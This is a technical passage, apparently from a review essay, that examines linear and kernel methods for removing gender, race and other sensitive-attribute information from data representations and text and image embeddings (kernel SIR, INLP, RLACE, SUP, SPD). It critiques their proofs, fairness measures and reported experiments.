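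Because of this identity, methods designed for linear directions also work for nonlinear functions. The bump κ(·, X) replaces the vector X, a function f replaces the direction b, and f(X) replaces bᵀX. By the representer theorem, the best-fitting function under a penalty on its norm is a weighted sum of the n bumps around the training points. The computation stays finite because n coefficients are enough to store this function.

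### Finding and removing the sensitive functions

Kernel versions of SIR already existed. Wu, Liang and Mukherjee (2013), in *Kernel Sliced Inverse Regression*, had added two types of regularization to make the method stable and had proved that its estimates converge to the right answer. Tan and colleagues cite a convergence rate of n^(−1/4) from this work, which means that halving the error takes sixteen times as many observations, compared with four times for linear SIR. Their own estimator comes from Tan and Mukherjee (2018), in *Learning Integral Representations of Gaussian Processes*. The full procedure is as follows:

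1. Compute the n × n kernel matrix K, whose entries are κ(x_i, x_j). If the vector a holds the coefficients of a function f, then Ka lists the values of f at the training points.
2. Slice the data by Z. Let Γ be the matrix that subtracts the overall mean from a list of n values, and let D be the matrix that subtracts the mean of each slice.
3. Solve the generalized eigenvalue problem ΓKa = τ(DK + nηI)a, where η is a small positive constant. The m solutions with the largest τ form the columns of W.
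4. Find all coefficient vectors q for which WᵀKΓKq = 0. Apart from a factor of 1/n, the left-hand side is the sample covariance between the removed functions and the function with coefficients q. A basis of these vectors forms the n − m columns of a matrix Q, and the corresponding functions span the fair subspace.
5. Represent a person x by the values of these functions at x, which are (κ(x, x₁), …, κ(x, x_n))Q.

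Multiplying the equation in step 3 by aᵀK shows what τ measures:

τ = (total variance of f) / (average variance of f within slices + η‖f‖²).

Kernel SIR therefore looks for functions that vary a lot overall but little within each gender. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct training points, some function equals 1 for every man in the sample and 0 for every woman. Without η, that function's τ would be infinite. The published pseudo-code sets η to 0.0001.

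Kernel SIR can solve the symmetric example from the previous section, where Z is 1 when the absolute value of X₁ exceeds 0.674 and linear SIR finds no direction. With the kernel (x · x′)², the function space consists of weighted sums of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The average of X₁² is 1.86 when Z is 1 and 0.14 when Z is 0, while the averages of X₁X₂ and X₂² are the same in both groups. Kernel SIR therefore identifies x₁², and the null-space step removes it and keeps x₁x₂ and x₂².

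Both kept functions have zero covariance with Z, as the proposition requires. But dividing the square of x₁x₂ by x₂² recovers x₁², which determines Z, so a predictor that can multiply and divide the representation's coordinates can recover Z exactly. Zero covariance with Z is guaranteed only for predictors that form weighted sums of the kept functions, as a kernel model does. Tan and colleagues therefore call their representation "model-aware", in contrast to methods whose output any model may use.

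Even when a kernel model's output has zero covariance with the sensitive attribute, applying a cut-off to it can produce unequal selection rates. In the first section's example, every man is at 0, half the women are at −1 and half are at +1, so a cut-off at 0.5 selects half the women and no men.

Tan and colleagues consider approximate normality reasonable for kernel models because the feature space has so many dimensions. This is doubtful for the Gaussian kernel, whose function space contains close approximations to every continuous function on a bounded region. If the space contains h, it also contains a function very close to h², and the average of h² given h is not linear in h, though normality would require it to be. When Z has two values, zero covariance still holds without normality, apart from the small effect of η, by the same argument about group means as in the linear case.

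That argument also connects the method to *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which computes random features that approximate the Gaussian kernel, averages them within each group, and projects out the differences between the averages. For a categorical attribute, the simplest version of *KINDER* removes essentially the same directions as kernel SIR followed by the null-space step. It also needs less memory, because random features take only a fixed number of values per biography, while the kernel matrix for the 397,340 biographies would have about 158 billion entries and fill more than a terabyte. Tan and colleagues had left randomized approximations to future work.

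### How many functions to remove

With kernels, the method can remove too much. It assumes that Z depends on X only through m functions, and when m = n, setting W to the identity matrix trivially satisfies this assumption. Every function then counts as sensitive, and the new representation is zero for everyone. This is perfectly fair but useless, so m has to be small.

For an attribute with N categories, Tan and colleagues remove at most N − 1 functions. This is enough if the function space is rich, because the probabilities P(Z = k | X = x) contain everything that X reveals about Z, and N − 1 of them determine the last. With a linear kernel, removing N − 1 functions is not always enough, because SIR can find no more than that and the sensitive subspace may be larger.

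According to the paper, a poorly chosen kernel harms accuracy but not fairness, as long as the m functions carry all the information about Z. Fixing m at one for gender does not guarantee that they do. A poor kernel may then miss some of this information and harm fairness instead of accuracy, possibly without the large prediction error that the paper gives as the warning sign.

For a continuous attribute such as age, the number of categories does not limit the number of functions. Tan and colleagues take the largest number for which the last eigenvalue exceeds a bound slightly below 1/n. Tan and Mukherjee had derived this bound as a minimum for genuine directions, but in their derivation the eigenvalues that reflect only noise also average about 1/n. The largest of these will usually exceed the bound, so the rule tends to select at least one function too many. When the rule is used to choose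 what to remove, this mistake reduces accuracy rather than fairness.

### Several attributes and equalized odds

With several sensitive attributes, Tan and colleagues run kernel SIR separately for each, place all the resulting functions side by side in W, and remove them together in one null-space step. Pooled marginal slicing averages the attributes' matrices and may drop a direction that matters for only one attribute, but here W includes every direction that kernel SIR finds. The procedure still handles the attributes one at a time, so, like pooled marginal slicing, it can miss information about their combination unless each combination gets its own slice.

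For equalized odds, the method applies SIR within each target class. In the example with two occupations, it finds the functions that distinguish female from male surgeons, then those that distinguish female from male nurses, and combines the two sets before the null-space step. Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires independence only among people with a positive target value, so the method needs only the functions from that class.

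The idea is sound, but Tan and colleagues' pseudo-code uses the covariance across the whole sample when it should use the covariance among surgeons. Proposition 1 applies among surgeons only if the kept functions are uncorrelated with the removed ones within that group, and the whole-sample covariance also reflects the differences between surgeons and nurses.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Half the people are surgeons and half are nurses. Within each occupation, both coordinates have variance 1 and zero covariance, and men are on average half a unit further right than women but no higher. The vertical coordinate has zero covariance with gender within each occupation, so the method should keep it. If surgeons are on average two units further right and two units higher than nurses, then across the whole sample each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The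 direction covariance-orthogonal to the horizontal is then the vertical coordinate minus half the horizontal coordinate. On this direction, men score a quarter of a unit lower than women in the same occupation, which violates equalized odds. Computing each class's null-space conditions from that class's own covariance would avoid the problem.

No method of this kind can ensure some fairness criteria. Calibration, for example, requires Y to be independent of Z given the prediction. A fair representation always allows a constant prediction, which is calibrated only if the groups have equal base rates. Tan and colleagues therefore exclude calibration, along with the requirement that a model be equally accurate for every group.

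### Trading fairness for accuracy by an angle

The fair subspace may contain no good predictor of the target Y. Tan and colleagues therefore run kernel SIR a second time with Y as the response, which yields d functions that span a predictive subspace. They then construct a model space between the fair and predictive subspaces, and a parameter ε between 0 and 1 controls its position.

The construction uses the principal angles between the fair subspace and the predictive subspace. The first is the smallest angle between a function in one subspace and a function in the other. The second is the smallest angle between functions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. This produces d pairs of unit-norm functions, u_i in the fair subspace and v_i in the predictive subspace, with cosines σ_i = ⟨u_i, v_i⟩. When σ_i = 1, the predictive function v_i is already fair.

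For each pair, the method rotates v_i towards u_i until the cosine of the angle between the result and u_i is at least ε. If σ_i already exceeds ε, v_i stays where it is. In symbols, the i-th function of the model space is

(γ_i − ρ_iσ_i)u_i + ρ_iv_i, with γ_i = max(σ_i, ε) and ρ_i = √((1 − γ_i²)/(1 − σ_i²)),

and ρ_i = 0 if σ_i = 1. With ε = 0 the model space equals the predictive subspace, and with ε = 1 it lies inside the fair one.

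Theorem 1 of the paper gives the distance from the model space to each of the other two. Write σ for the smallest cosine. The distances are

- √(1 − max(ε², σ²)) to the fair subspace, and
- max(0, ε√(1 − σ²) − σ√(1 − ε²)) to the predictive subspace.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.9. The least compatible pair is then 60 degrees apart, and the model's function is 0.65u + 0.50v. This function lies 26 degrees from the fair subspace and 34 degrees from the predictive subspace. The distances to the two subspaces are the sines of these angles, √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 and 0.9 × 0.866 − 0.5 × 0.436 = 0.56.

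| ε, when σ = 0.5 | Distance to fair subspace | Distance to predictive subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 |

A setting of 0.9 still leaves half of the original distance to the fair subspace. Raising the setting from 0.9 to 1 removes the other half, and settings below σ have no effect.

The theorem incorrectly defines the first distance as the norm of the difference between the projections onto the two spaces. That norm is always 1 when the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and the fair subspace normally has far more dimensions than the model space. The formula gives the greatest distance from any norm-one function in the model space to the fair subspace. This is still useful because it means that every model the method can produce is close to some fair function. With a Gaussian kernel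 and ε = 0.9, the model and that fair function differ at any point by at most 0.44 times the model's norm.

The reverse does not hold. Tan and colleagues use the theorem to argue that the model space contains a good approximation to the best fair model, but this does not follow. For example, when d = 1 and ε = 1, the model space contains only one fair function and its multiples, and the best fair predictor of Y may not be among them.

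### The fair Gaussian process

Tan and colleagues apply the construction to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Bayesian regression uses it as the prior, and the training data then determine which of its functions are most plausible. If all of these functions lie in the model space, every prediction has the chosen level of fairness.

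An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't have this property. Tan and Mukherjee recall from earlier work that when the RKHS of a covariance kernel κ has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the process lies outside that space with probability one. To solve this, Pillai and colleagues and Liang and colleagues proposed in 2007 to smooth a random function ν with the kernel, f(x) = ∫κ(x, z)ν(z)dμ(z), where μ is a measure that weights the points z. The resulting function always lies in the RKHS. Tan and Mukherjee later extended this method. The fair Gaussian process uses the model space's own kernel in place of κ.

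The version that Tan and colleagues run in practice is Bayesian linear regression on d features. A random function is a weighted sum of these features, which are the functions that span the model space, each shifted to have mean zero on the training data. The weights are jointly normal, and their covariance matrix is the one that makes the training data most probable.

### What the experiments measured

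The classification experiments used two standard datasets, Adult, where the target is income, and Compas, which concerns criminal reoffending. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both. Tan and colleagues varied ε and plotted the error rate on held-out data against unfairness, separately for demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds. They compared the fair process with five alternatives:

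- an ordinary Gaussian process with no fairness goal;
- a Gaussian process trained on LAFTR, a representation learned by competing against a network that tries to recover the attribute;
- FERM, which fits a classifier under a fairness constraint, in a linear and a nonlinear version;
- NCFR, a regression method that limits the correlation between predictions and attributes.

The fair process generally made fewer errors than the alternatives at the same level of unfairness, and its error approached that of the ordinary process as ε fell. On Compas, however, the process trained on LAFTR reached the lowest unfairness for equalized odds, with some loss of accuracy. Both versions of FERM, which target only equality of opportunity, failed on demographic parity. The error axes run from about 16% to 22% for Adult and from 24% to 30% for Compas, so the methods differ by a few percentage points.

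The regression experiments used two sensitive attributes at a time: race and origin for crime rates in US communities, gender and age for the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, and race and age for law school admissions. The fair process had lower error on all three datasets than NCFR, the only alternative that could handle two attributes. Its error also fell more steeply as the fairness requirement loosened. On the law school data, loosening the requirement could reduce error only slightly, since the error axis runs only from 0.35 to 0.37.

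All these comparisons measure unfairness as the absolute correlation between the prediction and the attribute. For equality of opportunity, Tan and colleagues computed it among people with a positive target value, and for equalized odds they took the larger of the correlations in the two target classes. Proposition 1 controls exactly this quantity, so the experiments test whether zero covariance holds on new data and provide little evidence about other forms of dependence.

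If both the prediction and the attribute are binary, zero correlation is equivalent to independence, so the measure fully captures demographic parity. This is not true for scores or for the regression targets. For example, a model's predicted crime rates could have the same average at every racial composition but vary much more at some compositions than at others. The correlation would be zero even though the predictions still depended on racial composition. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) lists several stricter measures for continuous attributes. One is the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximum correlation, the largest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the attribute. It is zero only if the prediction and the attribute are independent.

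Tan and colleagues also did not train a second model to recover gender from the kept features, a test that De-Arteaga and colleagues had run on the scrubbed biographies. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to fit a fair kernel model, but they don't show how much a different kind of model could recover about the sensitive attribute from the representation.

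## Removing the subspace from text embeddings, 2020 to 2024

Training a fresh classifier to recover the attribute became the standard test for text embeddings after Gonen and Goldberg used it to show how little Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection had removed. Their result was even worse for GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors trained from scratch to concentrate most of the gender information in the last coordinate. A classifier recovered a word's gender lean from those vectors 96.5% of the time.

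Gonen and Goldberg also proposed a test that counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male. For names of professions, the correlation between this count and the word's original lean was 0.75 before the projection and 0.61 after it. They considered this bias between neighbouring words the more dangerous kind. A classifier that screens résumés could learn to prefer men by connecting one stereotyped word with another, without using "he" or "she".

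### INLP and RLACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier choose the directions instead of relying on hand-picked word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from X. For a two-valued attribute, its weights form a single vector w.
2. Replace every x with x − (x · w)w/‖w‖². The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
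3. Train a new linear classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common category.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the widely used GloVe word embeddings, with the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates groups by the widest possible margin) distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy at first and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Learning the directions worked better than defining them by word pairs such as woman–man. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten word-pair directions. But a neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% of words correctly after 35 rounds. The researchers warned that INLP protects the attribute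 only from linear classifiers.

The tilted ellipse from the first section shows why one round of INLP is rarely enough. In that example, men are on average 0.5 units further right and 0.4 units higher than women, and the best linear predictor of gender uses only the horizontal position. INLP therefore removes the horizontal direction first. The vertical difference of 0.4 remains, so a second round removes the vertical direction, which leaves no dimensions. Removing one direction, that of the mean difference (0.5, 0.4), would have been enough, because both groups have the same mean along the perpendicular direction.

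Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that the same holds for linear regression in general. The best single direction to remove is the covariance between X and Z, while INLP starts with the regression coefficients. For classification they found no such formula, so they set up a game between a linear predictor θ and a projection P that removes k dimensions:

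min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when predicting Z from θᵀPx.

RLACE chooses the predictor's parameters θ to minimize the loss and the projection P to maximize it. Projection matrices are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so RLACE searches the larger set that includes all such averages. It alternates gradient steps for θ and P, and ends with a matrix close to a true projection.

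Removing one direction from GloVe embeddings with RLACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20 directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection along the difference between group means and obtained protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP, with fewer changes to words' nearest neighbours. The next section covers *LEACE*, a closed-form method from 2023.

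None of these methods stops nonlinear classifiers. After RLACE, a neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel both recovered the lean of more than 90% of the GloVe words. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) then applied the same game in a kernel's function space and trained a network to map the result back to ordinary vectors. This protected reasonably well against a classifier with the identical kernel. With a polynomial kernel, for example, recovery fell from over 99% to 59% on average. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time, and a small neural network was right 97% of the time whichever kernel they had used for the removal. The kernel method of Tan and colleagues may have the same weakness, since it also removes functions from only one function space.

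### Sufficient Universal Projection

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing with Sufficient Projection*, brought the central subspace to this problem. They start from an assumption they call weak linearity, which is that

Z = f(β₁ᵀX, …, β_qᵀX, ε)

for some unknown function f, q directions β and random noise ε. For example, Z could be sin(β₁ᵀX) + exp(−β₂ᵀX) plus noise. They contrast this with the "strong" linearity they attribute to INLP, where Z is a linear function of X.

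Weak linearity is the same as the definition of a dimension reduction subspace. Every attribute satisfies it if q equals the number of coordinates, so the assumption is restrictive only when q is small. Sliced inverse regression (SIR) also requires a different assumption, called the linearity condition, about the distribution of X.

Their method, Sufficient Universal Projection (SUP), works as follows:

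1. If Z is categorical with k categories, train a classifier to predict it from X, and replace each observation's category with the k predicted probabilities. Shi and colleagues use logistic regression. A numerical attribute stays as it is.
2. Take each coordinate of this response in turn and divide the observations into slices by its value. The experiments use 100 slices. Average X within each slice, multiply the averages by Σ⁻¹ and form the SIR matrix from the results.
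3. Combine the matrices for all coordinates into a weighted sum, as in pooled marginal slicing.
4. Take the q leading eigenvectors ψ₁, …, ψ_q of the sum.
5. Replace every x with x − (x · ψ₁)ψ₁ − … − (x · ψ_q)ψ_q.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ in step 2 combines SIR's whitening with its return to the original scale. All the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues together still span the correct subspace, but their order changes. Directions in which X varies little get more weight than in ordinary SIR, so with a small q, the method may not select the directions along which the slices differ most.

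Step 5 has the same problem as the first round of INLP. In the tilted ellipse, it removes the horizontal direction but leaves the vertical difference. Tan and colleagues' covariance-orthogonal direction avoids this. Shi and colleagues nevertheless claim in Theorem 6.1 that the projected vectors are independent of Z, and the next section examines that claim.

They choose q by cross-validation rather than with a statistical test for the dimension, such as the ladle estimator. In their plot for one dataset, accuracy and the gap between groups both fall as q grows. q therefore controls the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, much as ε does in the kernel method.

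### What the classifier step does to the assumption

Shi and colleagues emphasise that SUP places no constraint on f. For a categorical attribute, the logistic regression in step 1 does impose one. With k categories, the predicted probability of category j is

exp(a_j + w_jᵀX) / [exp(a₁ + w₁ᵀX) + … + exp(a_k + w_kᵀX)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the last category's term leaves only the differences w_j − w_k. All k probabilities therefore depend on X through at most k − 1 directions, even if the attribute itself depends on more. SIR then estimates the central subspace of these probabilities. This is the classifier's subspace, which may be smaller than the sensitive subspace.

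With two categories there is only one such direction, the weight vector w. Slicing by the predicted probability is the same as slicing by wᵀX, and under the linearity condition every slice average, once centred and multiplied by Σ⁻¹, is a multiple of w. So where SIR's theory applies, SUP with a two-valued attribute removes the same direction that INLP removes in its first round with the same classifier.

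Removing one direction would not be enough in practice. After one round of INLP on the biographies, gender could still be recovered 99.0% of the time. SUP can remove more directions because it divides the predicted probabilities into 100 slices, which can produce up to 99 eigenvectors, while SIR on the two original categories would produce one. The extra eigenvectors reflect sampling error and any curvature in the path of the average of X as the predicted probability rises. Removing them may well reduce leakage, but it can't be justified on the grounds that they belong to the central subspace.

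This step can miss symmetric relationships, such as the example from the second section where Z depends only on the absolute value of X₁. That example satisfies weak linearity with q = 1, but the best logistic regression has zero weight on every coordinate and predicts a probability of one half for everyone. Even a perfect classifier would not help SUP here, because SIR cannot find the direction either. But a more flexible classifier could help with asymmetric relationships that involve several directions.

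### Word embeddings after the projection

For the GloVe experiments, Shi and colleagues computed every word's cosine similarity with the he-minus-she direction. They labelled the 9,000 highest-scoring words male and the 9,000 lowest-scoring words female, then applied SUP to these labels. They repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests and took most of the comparison figures from *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021), which introduced DeSIP, a method that uses regressions between groups of words to determine how much gender information to remove.

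| Method | Clusters match lean | Correlation for professions | Classifier recovers lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 0.82 | 99.8% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 80.5% | 0.72 | 90.7% |
| DeSIP | 79.2% | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| INLP | 63.4% | 0.67 | 81.6% |
| SUP | 52.0% | 0.65 | 72.5% |

The first and third columns come from the clustering and classification tests described in the first section, with a support vector machine as the classifier. The second gives the results of the neighbour test on names of professions. SUP has the best figure in every column.

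Only the clustering result is close to what it would be if the projected vectors were independent of the lean. In that case, the classifier would be right about half the time on 4,000 balanced words, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy of 72.5% is 28 standard errors higher. This accuracy also implies a fairness gap. With equal groups, a rule that selects the words this classifier labels male would select male-leaning words at a rate 45 percentage points higher than female-leaning ones. The gap for INLP is 63 points.

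These figures are lower bounds on the leakage. The classifier learned from only 1,000 words, and a different type of classifier might do better, as the results for kernel erasure suggest. Gonen and Goldberg used a Gaussian kernel, but Shi and colleagues don't specify which kernel their classifier used. If it was linear, SUP failed to remove even the linear information.

A word's label depends almost entirely on its position along the he-minus-she direction, so the central subspace for this label is essentially that one direction, and SIR isn't needed to find it. Removing approximately this direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, leaves 90.7% of the labels recoverable. SUP's better figures therefore come from also removing directions that are correlated with the central subspace.

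Shi and colleagues also ran two word embedding association tests. One tests whether career words are closer to male names and family words closer to female names. The effect size is the difference in average association between the two sets of words, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. SUP reduced it from 1.91 to 0.57, slightly below INLP's 0.60, and the remaining association was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). But the sets are small, with eight words each in the version that Gonen and Goldberg list, so a moderate association can easily fail to reach significance.

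The other test, which uses pleasant and unpleasant words, showed no significant association even in the original embeddings (p = 0.09). SUP reduced its effect size from 0.70 to 0.12. Shi and colleagues omit a third test, on science and art, that *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* had included. In that test, DeSIP reduced the effect size from 0.99 to 0.01.

To check whether SUP damaged the embeddings, they compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings on eight datasets. The correlation rose on seven, for instance from 0.35 to 0.39 on SimLex-999, and fell from 0.65 to 0.63 on the eighth. INLP had raised the SimLex-999 correlation more, from 0.37 to 0.49, while removing a single direction with RLACE left it almost unchanged. The gain may therefore come from removing many directions of any kind, so it is weak evidence that SUP selects the right ones.

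### BERT and text classification

BERT is a language model that turns a text into a vector, so a word's representation depends on its context. To apply SUP to BERT, Shi and colleagues grouped words by their similarity to hints such as "he" and "she" for gender, "black people" and "white people" for race, and "Christianity", "Jewish" and "Islam" for religion. They then ran association tests on short template sentences containing the target words.

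The average effect size for gender fell from 0.62 to 0.22, whereas INLP lowered it to 0.20. For race it fell from 0.62 to 0.43, while INLP raised it slightly, to 0.64. For religion it fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test sometimes fails to detect bias in a language model.

The classification experiments are closer to practical use. In BIOS, the biography dataset, the target is occupation. MOJI consists of tweets in African-American or Standard American English, and the target is whether the sentiment is happy or sad. In the MOJI training data, 80% of the African-American English tweets are happy and 80% of the Standard American English tweets are sad. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between the two groups, combined across the target classes as a root mean square.

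The comparison includes FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), which trains a neural network to transform the vectors. It also includes two versions of kernel erasure.

| Method | BIOS accuracy | MOJI accuracy | BIOS gap | MOJI gap | BIOS seconds | MOJI seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT unchanged | 79.1% | 71.6% | 14.5 | 31.0 | – | – |
| INLP | 71.9% | 62.2% | 9.9 | 15.8 | 271 | 1,003 |
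| RLACE | 76.9% | 72.2% | 13.2 | 15.4 | 4,312 | 2,456 |
| FaRM | 55% | 63.5% | 7.9 | 14.0 | 6,723 | 4,162 |
| Kernel erasure, polynomial | 79.9% | 72.9% | 16.8 | 17.3 | 3,914 | 8,861 |
| Kernel erasure, Gaussian | 60.7% | 74.1% | 18.0 | 13.3 | 3,487 | 5,496 |
| SUP | 76.4% | 69.1% | 12.7 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 33 |

SUP's clearest advantage is speed. It took about a fortieth of INLP's time on BIOS and a thirtieth on MOJI, because it solves one eigenvalue problem instead of training a series of classifiers. It also achieved the smallest gap on MOJI. Its accuracy there is 2.5 points below that of unchanged BERT, although Shi and colleagues describe it as uncompromised. Kernel erasure with a Gaussian kernel is 5 points more accurate than SUP on MOJI, and its gap is only 2.8 points larger.

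On BIOS, SUP narrows the gap by a modest 1.8 points and loses 2.7 points of accuracy. INLP and FaRM reach smaller gaps but lose much more accuracy. RLACE is slightly more accurate than SUP but has a slightly larger gap.

RLACE did better in its original paper than in the table, and those results beat SUP's on both measures. Using frozen BERT vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues reported an accuracy of 78.9% and a gap of 10.9 after removing a single direction. Their figures for unchanged BERT and for INLP match those in the table, but Shi and colleagues do not explain why the RLACE figures differ. Kernel erasure with a Gaussian kernel also did much better in its own paper, with an accuracy of 74.2% on BIOS.

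RLACE's result on BIOS also shows that leakage and fairness gaps are only loosely connected. Removing that one direction cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority, but the gap in true positive rates shrank by only a quarter. One reason is that this gap compares women and men within an occupation, while the projection targets gender across the whole sample. When Ravfogel and colleagues developed INLP, they noticed that gender can be unrecoverable overall and still recoverable among nurses. For classification tasks, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, but SUP has no comparable step.

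The Toxic dataset contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the task is to identify toxic ones. The sensitive attribute is a vector of 50 numbers, each the relative frequency of a word that refers to a social group. INLP's classifiers are not designed for numerical attributes, but SUP skips the classifier here and slices on each number directly. It reduced the gap between groups, measured on non-toxic comments, from 7.34 to 5.95. The area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks toxic comments above others, fell only from 95.5 to 95.0.

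Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that SUP handles intersectional bias, because one comment can mention several groups. But pooled marginal slicing can miss information that lies only in a combination of the 50 frequencies. The fairness measure also compares single groups, so the experiment does not test whether, for example, comments about black gay people fare worse than comments about only black people or only gay people. Shi and colleagues report no other method's result on this dataset.

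### Projections in vision-language models and other recent work

The same approach has since spread to vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and texts in one vector space so that a caption lies close to a matching picture. An earlier method for these models, SFID, picks the individual coordinates that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, found that this hardly works. After SFID had replaced 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates, a linear classifier still recovered gender from photographs of faces 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% before. Of the 100 coordinates selected for gender, 37 were also among the 100 selected for race.

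Their alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), removes directions found by INLP, then adds back the part of an average ambiguous image that lies in the removed subspace. This added vector is the same for every image, so it cannot reveal anyone's gender. Adding it raised accuracy on an occupation task by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier recovered each attribute after the removal.

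| Directions removed | Gender | Race (seven groups) | Age (nine groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 5 for race | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 5 for age | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

The first five directions are fairly specific to their attribute, but removing ten for age destroys most of the information about gender and race while barely reducing the remaining information about age. Zhao and colleagues therefore remove five in their other experiments, although even a linear classifier can then still predict gender correctly about two-thirds of the time.

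SPD's effect on the models' behaviour depends on the task. With one version of CLIP, a measure of how far image search results depart from the dataset's gender balance fell from 0.17 to 0.07, with no loss of retrieval accuracy. But when the image generator Stable Diffusion XL was given prompts that named a profession but no gender, the more common gender made up an average of 83% of each profession's pictures before SPD and 79% after.

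Zhao and colleagues also report that SPD lowers the average disparity across 52 occupations from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points, while SFID lowers it to 10.2. Their formula averages the differences in how often the model assigns each occupation to each group. Those differences add up to at most 200 points, so their average across 52 occupations cannot exceed 3.8. The reported figures must therefore measure something else, perhaps gaps in accuracy within each occupation.

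Evaluations of these methods also differ in their results. Zhao and colleagues found that SFID lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on the occupation task by about one point and the disparity by 1.5 points. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), SFID lowered the same model's F1 score on the same dataset from 59.2 to 50.8 and left the average equalized-odds gap at about 9.4. This F1 score counts rare occupations as heavily as common ones, which may explain part of the difference. Two competing methods, FairerCLIP and PRISM, lowered F1 by about as much and narrowed the average gap by less than a point.

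Losing useful information is a general problem with linear removal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to retain more of this information gave up the guarantee against linear classifiers, and proposes a method that keeps both the information and the guarantee.

INLP is still in use. *IndicFairFace* (2026) applies it to geographical bias in images of Indian faces and stops once a linear classifier's accuracy falls to about 50%. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) first computes random features that approximate a Gaussian kernel, then runs INLP on them. This extends the protection to some nonlinear classifiers, but the experiments with kernel erasure give little reason to expect protection against others.

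Some recent evaluations again use the kind of test that Gonen and Goldberg criticised. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) removes a direction for grammatical gender from the vectors of inanimate nouns, and measures success by how far the nouns still differ along that direction. An orthogonal projection makes this difference zero for any set of vectors, even if a classifier could still recover every noun's gender from the remaining coordinates.

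## When removing the subspace gives independence

Shi and colleagues claim that their projection makes a representation independent of the sensitive attribute, yet a classifier could still recover the gender lean of 72.5% of their projected GloVe words. Estimation error could explain part of this, but the claim also fails with unlimited data and a perfectly known sensitive subspace, because the proof leaves out an assumption.

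### The missing premise

Let BᵀX be the sensitive part of X, meaning its coordinates along the sensitive subspace. Let K be the part that a method keeps, which can be any function of X. Then K is independent of Z if two premises hold:

1. Z is independent of X given BᵀX.
2. K is independent of BᵀX.

To prove this, note that by the first premise the probability of Z = z given the whole vector X depends only on BᵀX. Call it h(BᵀX). For any set C of possible values of K,

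P(K ∈ C and Z = z) = E[1(K ∈ C) h(BᵀX)] = P(K ∈ C) E[h(BᵀX)] = P(K ∈ C) P(Z = z),

where 1(K ∈ C) is 1 if K lies in C and 0 otherwise. The first equality holds because X determines K. The second uses the second premise, and the third holds because the average of h over all X is P(Z = z).

The lemma also holds approximately. Under the first premise, K cannot contain more information about Z than about the sensitive part, BᵀX, so if K is nearly independent of BᵀX, it is also nearly independent of Z.

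The first premise is the definition of a dimension reduction subspace. In Theorem 6.1 of the SUP paper, Shi and colleagues assume only this premise and conclude that the projected vectors are independent of Z. They argue that Z depends only on the sensitive part, so what remains after deleting that part must be independent of Z. This follows only if the remainder contains no information about the deleted part, which is the second premise.

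A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with correlation 0.6, and let Z be the sign of X₁. The sensitive subspace is the first axis, so SUP deletes X₁ and keeps X₂. Two standard normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 70.5% for ρ = 0.6. Guessing Z from the sign of X₂ is therefore right 70.5% of the time. The average of X₂ is 0.48 in one group and −0.48 in the other, so the kept part isn't even uncorrelated with Z.

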